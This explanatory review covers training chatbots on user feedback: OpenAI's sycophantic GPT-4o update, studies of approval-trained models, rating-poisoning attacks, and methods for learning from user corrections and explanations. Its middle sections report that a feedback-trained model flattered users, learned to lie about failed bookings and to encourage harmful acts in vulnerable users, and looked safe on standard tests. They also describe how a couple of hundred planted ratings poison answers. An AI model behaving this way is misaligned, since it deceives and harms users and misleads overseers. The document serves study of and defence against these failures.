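OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release the flattering update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. When OpenAI trains a model on rewards, it combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight it gives each signal affects how the model behaves.

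For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs from ChatGPT. It also gave the model more recent data and changed how it used its memory of a user's earlier conversations. The update generally did well in the company's own tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. The tests OpenAI used to decide on releases did not measure sycophancy. The company released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

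OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers, and patterns of use. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-ups is likely to do well on such a test, so the good result was weak evidence that the answers were better. The testers' unease was more informative because it did not depend on the same ratings.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. ChatGPT now flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

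Fortune (2025) reported that an online tester known as Pliny had compared the old and new prompts. According to Pliny, the old prompt included the instruction to "match the user's vibe", while the new one included the instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, told Fortune that the problem came from how companies train models to be helpful and that nobody could yet fully solve it.

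OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, not just the thumbs signal, may have combined to cause the problem, although each had looked beneficial by itself. It believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift. Memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. The company also says the thumbs signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

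This account does not give the weight of the thumbs signal or compare models trained with and without it, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said more simply that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) makes a stronger claim than OpenAI's own account. This New York Times report, which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, says that teams at the company identified the cause as giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. The accounts also differ about the warnings. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel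 to discuss the problem before the release.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence came from testers' judgement and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce small updates along with their known limitations.

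In its first statement, the company promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would be hard to do well if it measured satisfaction by whether people returned. Four employees said users in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily to the flattering version, so that measure would have favoured the update. Meta chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use, but its reward model still learned to score farewells higher.

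### Ratings after the rollback

The restored version of GPT-4o was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, including the one the company had just restored. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and challenged delusional thinking. Stanford psychiatrists and Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

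Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder. That October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI also let customers choose a personality, such as "candid" or "friendly". This can satisfy users who want warmth without changing the default for everyone, but a user who wants constant agreement may still choose the personality most likely to provide it.

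The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* reports that engineers trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, as well as on thumbs ratings. ChatGPT showed users these pairs millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on the choices improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning. But users liked the model, so engineers kept relying on such signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

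The Journal reported that Altman also referred to user signals in a memo to staff. This was probably the "code red" memo of December 1, 2025. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that the memo called for a surge of work on improving ChatGPT. In 2026, Shapira and colleagues wrote that sycophancy can persist in the most advanced models, though the study they cite for this is from 2025.

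### Manipulating the users who can be manipulated

Before the GPT-4o episode, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what training for approval could lead a model to do (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They used KTO to train a small Llama 3 model over several rounds, with other language models playing the users and supplying the ratings. In each of four settings, the simulated users sometimes approved of answers that were bad for them.

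| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations like therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To lie about the booking or talk the user out of it |
| Advice about a harmful action | A pleasant experience soon after taking the action | To leave out the drawbacks and encourage the action |
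| Political questions | Agreement with the user's opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model had been through safety training and rarely behaved this way, except in some of the advice conversations. It learned the harmful behaviour within a few rounds.

In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad answers. The researchers then repeated the therapy setting with only 2% of users rewarding them. The model received background information about each user, and learned to encourage harmful wishes in the vulnerable 2% while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. This happened even when the background information didn't call a user gullible, because the model could learn from other cues.

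Such behaviour would be easy to miss. A developer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing none that involved a vulnerable user. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted the 2%. The information a real chatbot stores about a user might contain similar cues.

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, so the model appeared safer than it was. The second was to have another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This worked better in several cases, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead began to discourage users from booking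 at all, which is harder to recognise as deception.

When the researchers asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They call this motivated reasoning, though written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

The same team repeated the training on Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour increased too. Neither test involved real people, and the researchers acknowledge that some of their settings are unrealistic, but they argue that the danger remains as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful answers. They also cite research by Wen and colleagues, published at about the same time, in which models trained on feedback from real evaluators learned to convince them that wrong answers were right. Those models were not learning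 to pick out vulnerable individuals, so the research supports only part of the result. Meta's later experiment found reward hacking with real users, but its published measures would not show whether the chatbot treated vulnerable people differently.

### Planted ratings

People can also deliberately give false ratings to change how a chatbot answers everyone else. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested this on open models with about 7 billion parameters. The attacker could only write requests and rate the answers, as an ordinary user can. In most tests, the attacker planted 200 of the 2,000 training examples.

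After this training, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in up to 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5% before. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. When the researchers asked for code, 60% of the answers contained the security weakness that the planted ratings had favoured. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who relied on such a test would not notice the attack.

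The number of planted ratings mattered more than their share of the data. About 100 were enough for a clear effect in the news test, and the model still chose the false news 73% of the time even alongside 10,000 ordinary examples. Collecting more honest feedback may therefore do little to weaken an attack.

The effect was much weaker when the model answered factual questions in its own words. Models trained on up to 5,000 examples did not repeat the false claims about the animal and the news, even when 40% of the examples were planted. With 5,000 planted examples out of 10,000, the claims appeared in 16% of answers. The attack also had less effect with DPO than with KTO. With DPO, it reached 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% in open answers. Hillel and colleagues tested no defences, and companies may already filter out such ratings.

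Other research gives different estimates of how much data an attacker must add or change. *SAFER* (2025) cites studies in which planting 0.5% of the preference data, or reversing 0.3% of the labels, was enough to manipulate a model. But *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who can only add examples may need a large number of them. The 0.3% figure applies to an attacker who can choose which existing labels to reverse. A chatbot's users cannot change one another's ratings, so they would need access to the company's data to reverse labels this way.

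Defences can work before, during or after training. Developers can filter out suspicious ratings, for instance by comparing the judgements of several models. *SAFER* examines which internal features of a reward model respond to each example, to find the preferences that most need checking. The 2026 paper changes DPO so that a limited number of reversed labels does less damage. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) certifies how well a learning process withstands an attacker who adapts as training proceeds. It does this for a very simple reward model, so its guarantees do not apply to a full chatbot.

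A company could also limit how many ratings it counts from each account, much as Dai and colleagues limited the influence of doctors who left many comments about an AI scribe. This would not stop someone with hundreds of accounts, but those accounts might share other patterns, which might make them easier to trace. The methods for tracing bad data worked best when the data came from a distinct source.

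Filtering out suspicious ratings can also remove honest ones. If a company discarded every rating that disagreed with the majority, it would remove some attacks, but also the thumbs-downs from the few people who object to being flattered.

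## Training on what users write after a bad answer

A thumbs-down records only that a user disliked an answer, but the user's next message often explains why. Suppose a shop employee asks a chatbot for a two-sentence email telling a customer that a parcel is late, and gets five sentences. The employee replies, "Two sentences, please, and offer free postage on the next order. What's the courier's number?" Here the employee points out a broken requirement, adds a new request and asks an unrelated question. Researchers have tried to train on such messages by having a model rewrite the failed answer, or by using the message to identify which words in it were at fault, but they disagree about how much the user's words add.

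### Rewriting the failed answer

Liu and colleagues tested rewriting on the LMSYS and WildChat conversations in which they had studied users' feedback. For each answer that had drawn an objection, they had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than the ones in those conversations, write two replacements. They gave it the request, the failed answer and the objection for one replacement, and only the request for the other. Comparing the two separates the benefit of the user's feedback from the benefit of using a stronger model.

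A reward model then scored the replacements. When its input included only the original request, the version that used the objection won 19% of comparisons on LMSYS and 9% on WildChat. When its input also included the objection, that version won 48% and 44%.

The researchers also fine-tuned two older models with 7 billion parameters, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 replacements of each kind. They tested the resulting models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and on 500 requests from WildBench, which come from real users and are longer and more complex. GPT-4 graded the answers, and higher scores are better on both tests.

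| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench: untrained | From scratch | With objection | WildBench: untrained | From scratch | With objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.09 | 6.53 | 6.68 | 26.0 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.09 | 6.38 | 6.86 | 26.0 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 3.09 | 5.87 | 5.86 | −19.0 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 3.09 | 5.77 | 6.32 | −19.0 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

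On MT-Bench, using the objection did better than starting from scratch in three of the four comparisons and practically the same in the fourth, but on WildBench it did worse in all four. Vicuna scored lower than it had before the training. Mistral improved greatly either way, presumably because GPT-4o-mini's answers were much better than its own.

Liu and colleagues suggest that users already state clearly what they want in WildBench requests, and that training a model to guess unspoken wishes makes it follow clear instructions less closely. For example, a rewrite of the shop's email that uses the employee's reply will offer free postage. If a developer trains a model to give that rewrite in response to the original request, which never mentioned postage, the model may start making offers that nobody has approved.

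Some of the training data probably contained no objection. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to find the objections, but when they checked it against their own labels, only 29.9% of the messages it marked as negative feedback were marked correctly. If the training set was similar, many of the answers were rewritten in response to a new question rather than an objection.

For comparison, they used KTO to train the same models only on whether the feedback was positive or negative. This left Vicuna's MT-Bench score almost unchanged and lowered its WildBench score to 21.3 with LMSYS data and 24.3 with WildChat data. However, the rewrites had an advantage in this comparison because the KTO training included no answers from a stronger model.

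### Rewriting without a stronger model

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, revise each of its failed answers in light of the user's reply. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the revision to the original. This also trains the model away from the bad answer, whereas Liu and colleagues trained their models only to imitate good ones. In Jin's tests it worked better than imitation. The model also received a summary of the user's preferences from earlier conversations, so it could learn to link a correction to the kind of person who made it.

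OpenAI's o3 compared the model's answers with ChatGPT's original answers to WildChat users, taking each user's earlier conversations into account. Before this training, the model won 32.5% of comparisons. Training on from-scratch revisions raised this to 46.3%, and training on revisions guided by the user's reply raised it to 52.0%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a general test with no information about the user, the two kinds of training were nearly equal, at 34.7% and 35.2%. The user's words helped mainly when the test rewarded answers suited to that user.

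Ten people also compared answers and preferred the trained model to the untrained one 72.6% of the time. They did not compare it with the model trained on revisions from scratch, so their choices do not show how much the users' replies contributed.

Nearly all of the gain depended on filtering. The researchers discarded any revision that a reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality examples. In this comparison, the win rate in the test based on users' histories rose by 23.4 points with filtering and 2.5 points without it.

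### Learning from the original answer

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compares the probability the model assigns to each part of its original answer before and after it is given the user's next message. The method doesn't require a rewritten answer. In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants the answer YES or NO. The model replies, "YES, water is wet." and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." Given the complaint, the model assigns a much lower probability to the extra words, so training can discourage them while leaving "YES" alone.

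The method works on tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model writes one at a time. It has four steps:

1. The model reads the conversation so far, x, and writes an answer, y. The training program records the probability of each token.
2. The user sends another message, o.
3. The same model reads x again, with o added as a future message that should guide its answer. It does not write a new answer. The program records the probability that the model now gives to each token of the old one.
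4. The program compares the two probabilities for each token and adjusts the weights.

The comparison for token i is a log-ratio:

Aᵢ = ln [π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎)]

Here π is the model's probability for the token and y₍<ᵢ₎ is the tokens before it. Suppose the model gives the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.6 without the complaint and 0.1 with it. Then A is ln(0.1 / 0.6), or about −1.79, and training makes the comma less likely in that position. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.7 to 0.9, its A is about 0.25, and training makes it slightly more likely. If the message does not change a token's probability, A is 0 and the token has no effect on the weights.

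Kleine Buening and colleagues call this self-distillation. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the probabilities of another, the teacher. Here the student and the teacher are the same model, but only the teacher has seen the user's next message. On average, the steps above reduce this loss:

L = Σᵢ KL(student's probabilities for token i ‖ teacher's probabilities for token i)

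KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For sets p and q it is Σ p ln(p / q). In the example, suppose the model can only add a comma after "YES" or stop. The student's probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and the teacher's are 0.1 and 0.9, so the divergence is 0.6 ln 6 + 0.4 ln(0.4 / 0.9), or about 0.75. It reaches zero when the student, without needing the complaint, stops as often as the teacher does.

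A message unrelated to the answer should have little effect. When a simulated user asked for an email and then asked "What is 27*4?", the log-ratios were close to zero throughout the email. When the user instead followed up by asking for a more formal tone, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" had strongly negative log-ratios. These are selected examples, but they show how the method could handle new questions without a separate program to filter them out.

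### Results for four models

The researchers trained four models on about 14,000 WildChat conversations that another team had selected for signs of feedback. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the answers in these conversations, so the four models were learning from another model's mistakes, and the method is only an approximation in that case. The table shows each model's score before and after training. The two Olmo models are versions of one model from different stages of its development.

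| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

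Qwen3-4B gained the most on AlpacaEval but got worse on Arena-Hard's hard prompts, which cover mathematics and coding. Kleine Buening and colleagues think the method works best when a model can already interpret the user's message reliably, because a model that misreads a complaint makes a poor teacher. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same conclusion from other research and cites a comparison in which advice extracted from critiques worked better than the raw critiques.

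AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares other models' answers, to decide which answer is better. IFEval uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions such as a length limit. The gains on IFEval are smaller, from 0.2 to 1.3 points, and the smallest could be due to chance, since the researchers give no margins of error.

When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B simply to imitate the answers in the conversations, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, so the gains did not come from copying those answers. When they trained Qwen3-8B on randomly chosen WildChat conversations instead of selected ones, its AlpacaEval score rose by 1.4 points instead of 2.6, and its score on hard prompts fell by 0.6 instead of rising by 1.5. The method can therefore work despite messages that contain no feedback, but selecting conversations still helps.

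### Whose wishes the training serves

Kleine Buening and colleagues also derive what the method optimises under two simplifying assumptions. One is that users are more likely to send messages that bring them more reward, r, which here means whatever they want from the conversation. The other is that the model treats the message as evidence about which answer would have been best, following Bayes' rule. Adding up Aᵢ over a whole answer then gives:

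ln [π(y | x, o) / π(y | x)] = ln [p(o | x, y) / p(o | x)]

Here p is the probability that the user sends the message o. The right-hand side, averaged over the messages the user might send, equals r(x, y) minus a term that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The training therefore pushes the model towards answers that the user finds rewarding. Real users and models fit these assumptions only loosely, but the result shows that the method has no standard for a good answer other than what the user finds rewarding. If users object when a chatbot corrects them, the method can teach the chatbot to agree with them, as training on thumbs-ups can.

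In one simulation, Qwen3-4B quickly learned from the messages of a user who liked short, casual answers for beginners. Its answers beat the untrained model's in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 messages, and in more than 95% after 200. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences, the model soon adapted. The same process can also reduce flattery when a user dislikes empty praise, as another simulated user did. Language models played the users and judged the answers, and real users would probably be less consistent.

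The researchers warn that users could steer a model towards misleading or unsafe answers over time, because the method does not distinguish honest feedback from manipulation. They suggest adding principles to the teacher's prompt on how to interpret what users say, but have not tested this.

### Planted errors

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argued in September 2026 that users' objections are not too noisy to learn from, and that earlier researchers missed their value because LLM judges undervalue the corrections. To test this on answers with known faults, they took o3's answers to 500 difficult requests, mostly about coding and mathematics, and had Gemini 3 Flash write four faulty versions of each, one for each of four kinds of error. One error removed the condition from a database command meant to delete inactive accounts, so that it would delete every account. People checked 64 of the 2,000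 faulty answers and judged 92.2% to be clearly wrong.

Gemini 3 Flash also wrote a short complaint about each error, in the style of a hurried user. A large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, then tried to improve the answers with and without the complaint. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each attempt had fixed the error. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints from public collections of conversations.

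| Model and answers | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Small model, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Large model, real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Small model, real complaints | 26% | 53% |

The paper's text and tables give different results for the small model on planted errors. The table above uses the figures from the text, while the paper's tables give 49.2% and 80.8%. The complaint makes a large difference in both sets of figures.

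Even vague complaints helped a little. According to the paper's tables, the small model fixed 81% of the errors when the complaint included the correction, 66% when it only described the problem, and about 60% when it only indicated that the answer was wrong. For the large model, the vaguest complaints added only about 3 percentage points.

### Judges that prefer the unfixed answer

Don-Yehiya and colleagues next showed Gemini 3.1 Pro both rewrites, but not the complaint, and asked which was better. In the cases they examined, only the rewrite that used the complaint had fixed the problem, so a good judge should nearly always have chosen it. For planted errors, Gemini chose the fixed answer in 80.9% of the small model's cases but only 54.6% of the large model's. For real complaints, it did so in 54% of the small model's cases and 34% of the large model's.

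When the judge compared an original answer with a copy that differed only by a planted error, it preferred the original at least 96% of the time. But a rewrite changes many things at once, and models that had not seen the complaint made more improvements to style, such as clearer formatting. A neat answer with a dangerous database command can look better than a plainer answer with a safe one.

The judge may also miss the same errors as the model that wrote the answers. To test this, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash judge the small model's rewrites. It chose the fixed version 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the error without help, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed the complaint. An objection is most valuable when the model would not have noticed the problem without it, but a similar model is then more likely to misjudge the result. A developer who relies on such a judge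 could reject the most useful corrections.

The same weakness could affect the filter that Jin and colleagues found essential, a reward model that discarded revisions it scored below the original answer. If so, it would have removed some genuine corrections along with the bad revisions, but nobody has measured how many.

### How strong the evidence is

The results for planted errors are convincing but limited. Human annotators agreed closely with the model's verdicts on whether rewrites had fixed the planted errors (Cohen's kappa of 0.81). The simulated user knew exactly what was wrong because the same model had planted the error, whereas real users can be mistaken. The experiment did not test what happens when a model follows a false correction.

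The results for real complaints are much less certain. Kappa was only 0.24 on 63 rewrites from real conversations, which would mean about 70% agreement if chance alone produced 60%. The model's verdicts also determined which rewrites counted as fixed, so the judge may have been right in some cases where it seemed to choose the wrong answer.

The test for real complaints also favours the rewrites that used them. Since nobody knew whether the original answer was wrong, Gemini 3.1 Pro checked only whether the rewrite did what the user had asked. A model that has read the complaint will usually do this more often than one that has not, even if the answer is no better. The large model's 19-point gain may therefore partly reflect its ability to follow instructions.

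The results also apply only to the 47.9% of feedback that passed the researchers' filter for personal preferences. The researchers expect the benefits to carry over to training, but they did not train any models. A model that can use a complaint in its prompt may still learn the wrong general lesson when trained on it.

### How far the findings agree

Biased judges could explain part of the rewriting result. When Liu's reward model was not given the user's objection, it rarely preferred rewrites that used it, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues would predict. But even when the model was given the objection, those rewrites won slightly less than half the time. The bias also doesn't explain why the rewrites helped on MT-Bench but hurt on WildBench, since GPT-4 graded both. Perhaps judges miss more corrections in long, difficult answers, but nobody has tested this.

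How the studies selected feedback explains more. Liu and colleagues trained on everything their unreliable detector marked as an objection, including personal preferences. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed such preferences, and Jin and colleagues found that their method barely worked without a filter. Well-founded objections can therefore be useful even though users' unfiltered messages make a poor training set. Self-distillation may work better on unfiltered messages because an irrelevant message changes few of the model's probabilities, whereas rewriting turns every message into a complete new answer for the model to train on.

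A later study suggests that noise is not the only problem, because even clear feedback does little good if a model applies it too widely. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) compared self-distillation with fine-tuning on rewrites, using simulated feedback on the MemoryBench tasks. Qwen3-8B scored 49.2 before training, 48.6 after fine-tuning on rewrites and 49.6 after self-distillation. For Ministral3-14B, the scores were 49.8, 49.3 and 48.7. Neither method helped much, although another model rated 97.0% of the simulated users' first replies as relevant, specific and possible to act on, compared with 50.4% of those from real WildChat users. Li and colleagues were promoting a rival method and ran the older ones themselves, so their results need independent confirmation.

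### Requirements and optional wishes

Li and colleagues' method, SLIFT, tries to limit where each lesson applies. A model first splits the user's message into separate points. For each one, it asks whether every fully correct answer to the original request would have to satisfy it. The employee's message about the late parcel contains one point of each kind:

- "Two sentences" is a requirement, because the original request set that limit.
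- Free postage is an optional wish. It is compatible with the request, but an email without it would still be correct.
- The courier's number is a separate question, so the model learns nothing from it.

Requirements change the chatbot's default behaviour through self-distillation, with a teacher that sees only the requirements from the message. Optional wishes train a second component, which reads each finished answer and learns to suggest a change only when something in the request or the answer makes the wish relevant. The chatbot should therefore not offer free postage just because one employee once asked for it.

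In the WildChat data that Li and colleagues used, Qwen3-8B classified 19.4% of users' points as requirements, 42.9% as optional wishes and 37.7% as neither. By this measure, only about a fifth of what users say should change the chatbot's answers for everyone. That share is much lower than the 47.9% that passed Don-Yehiya's filter, partly because the criteria differ. A suggestion that would improve an answer for most people may pass the filter even if the answer was acceptable without it.

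SLIFT raised the average MemoryBench score to 55.9 for Qwen3-8B and 53.2 for Ministral3-14B. After training on real WildChat feedback, Ministral3-14B improved by 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval, while its score on MMLU-Pro's knowledge questions hardly changed. When the researchers included optional wishes in the default behaviour along with the requirements, the IFEval score fell from 69.7 to 67.6. It fell further, to 57.6, when they removed the training examples that taught the second component to leave an answer alone. This was about eight points below the untrained model, so on this test, learning from past objections without learning when to ignore them was worse than no training.

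*Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) describes a model that keeps a set of guesses about each user's preferences and revises them as the conversation continues. The student and the teacher both see these guesses, but only the teacher sees the user's next message. The student can then learn to follow a preference included in the guesses, such as a wish for short emails, without also writing short emails for users who never asked for them.

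## Correcting a model's reasons as well as its answers

When a model gives the right answer for a bad reason, the user has no wrong answer to correct. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports this fault in a classifier that was very good at recognising horses in photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures in a well-known collection had a tag in the lower left corner naming their source, and the classifier relied mainly on the tag. The researchers discovered this with a heatmap, which marks the parts of an image that contributed most to an answer. Removing the tag made the classifier's score for "horse" much lower, and adding one to a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

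More labels from the same collection would not help, because every tagged picture of a horse is already labelled correctly. The user needs a way to say that the picture shows a horse but the tag is not evidence of one.

### Changing the weights of words

In explanatory debugging, software shows the reasons for a prediction and lets the user correct them directly. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes EluciDebug, a program that sorts messages into two folders with a Naive Bayes classifier. It shows the words behind each prediction and a bar for every word the classifier uses. Users can add or remove words and drag a bar up or down to change a word's importance. In Stumpf's earlier experiments, people's suggestions about words had sometimes made a classifier less accurate. EluciDebug therefore shows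 the effect of each change immediately and has an undo button.

The bars change this estimate of how common a word is in a folder:

P(word | folder) = (v + F) / (V + T)

F is the number of times the word appears in the folder's labelled messages, and T is the total for all the words the classifier uses. The program adds v imaginary appearances to each word's count, normally one, and V is the total added across all the words. Suppose "goalie" appears once in the hockey folder, T is 150 and the classifier uses 50 words. The estimate is (1 + 1) ÷ (150 + 50), or 1%. If the user drags the bar for "goalie" up until v is 5, the estimate becomes (1 + 5) ÷ (150 + 54), or 2.9%, and the word counts for more as a sign of hockey. The program raises v as labelled messages accumulate, so that the correction keeps its effect.

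Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people with little or no programming experience 30 minutes to improve a classifier that sorted messages about hockey and baseball. The classifier started with five labelled messages on each sport, and participants could label any of 1,185 others. Forty people used the full program, and 37 used a version that only let them label messages. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of messages in a folder that belong there and R is the share of messages belonging in that folder that the classifier put there.

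| Average per participant | Could correct reasons | Could only label |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Words added, removed or adjusted | 61 | 0 |
| F1, using a limited set of words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1, using every word in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding of the classifier (out of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |

People who could correct the classifier's reasons got better results while using it than people who could only label messages. But when the researchers later retrained the classifiers on every word in the labelled messages, the label-only group's classifiers did better, because that group had labelled almost four times as many messages. After equal numbers of actions, the label-only group never did better. Correcting reasons is therefore most useful when labels are scarce or slow to produce, such as when someone wants a new folder today and has only a few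 messages to put in it.

### Penalising the wrong reason

A neural network that classifies images has no list of words to adjust, and the importance of one pixel can depend on all the others. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use the input gradient instead, which measures how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. A person marks the inputs that should not matter, and training penalises the model for being sensitive to them. The loss is:

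L = −Σ y_nk ln ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ (A_nd × ∂(Σₖ ln ŷ_nk) / ∂x_nd)² + λ₂ Σ θᵢ²

The terms are:

- y_nk is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_nk is the probability the model gives to that class. The first sum is the usual loss for wrong answers.
- x_nd is input d of example n, such as one pixel.
- A_nd is 1 if a person has marked that input as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so unmarked inputs add nothing to the second sum.
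- The fraction with ∂ is the input gradient, here the slope of the log-probabilities added up over all classes.
- θᵢ are the model's parameters. The third sum is a common penalty that discourages large ones.
- λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

Suppose a horse classifier has two inputs, one for a mane and one for a tag, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. It adds up the weights of the inputs that are present, subtracts 2 to get z, and converts z into the probability of a horse, p = 1 / (1 + e^−z). With two classes, the slope for an input with weight w is w(1 − 2p). The table compares two possible models on a photograph of a horse with both a mane and a tag, after the user has marked the tag as irrelevant. λ₁ is 0.001 and λ₂ is 0.0001.

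| | Relies on the tag | Relies on the mane |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (mane, tag) | 1, 5 | 6, 0 |
| Probability of a horse | 98% | 98% |
| Loss for the answer | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Penalty for the reason | 0.023 | 0 |
| Penalty for large parameters | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Total loss | 0.044 | 0.022 |
| Probability of a horse: horse without a tag | 27% | 98% |
| Probability of a horse: car with a tag | 95% | 12% |

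The usual loss cannot distinguish the two models, but the extra penalty makes training favour the one that relies on the mane. However, if p is exactly 50%, the slopes for the two classes cancel out, and the penalty is zero no matter how much the model relies on the tag.

Choosing λ₁ is also difficult. Developers normally pick such settings by testing on held-back data, but held-back photographs from the same collection would have the same tags. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the losses for answers and reasons are about the same size. If λ₁ is far too high, the model fails to learn the answers and does no better than guessing.

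The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. During training the patch's shade revealed the digit, but in the test the shade was random. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in the test. When they marked the patches as irrelevant, the network did about as well as a network trained on the original digits, which scored 96%. In another test, with small coloured images, marking 50 examples (0.2% of the data) was enough to switch the model from one rule to another, as long as every training batch included some of them.

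The method can also help when nobody knows which inputs to mark. The software trains a model, marks the inputs it was most sensitive to, and trains another model that has to avoid relying on them. An expert can then choose among models that reach similar accuracy for different reasons. On the digits, the second model already did not rely on the decoy.

### Turning a correction into examples

The penalty requires a model whose slopes the software can calculate. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) proposes explanatory interactive learning, in a version that works with any kind of classifier. The software picks an example and shows the user the model's prediction and the reasons for it. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but the reasons are wrong, the user marks the parts that should not have counted. The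 software then makes copies of the example, replaces those parts with random values or with parts of other examples, keeps the label and retrains the model. For the horse, the copies would have random pixels in place of the tag and still carry the label "horse", so the tag would become a less reliable clue.

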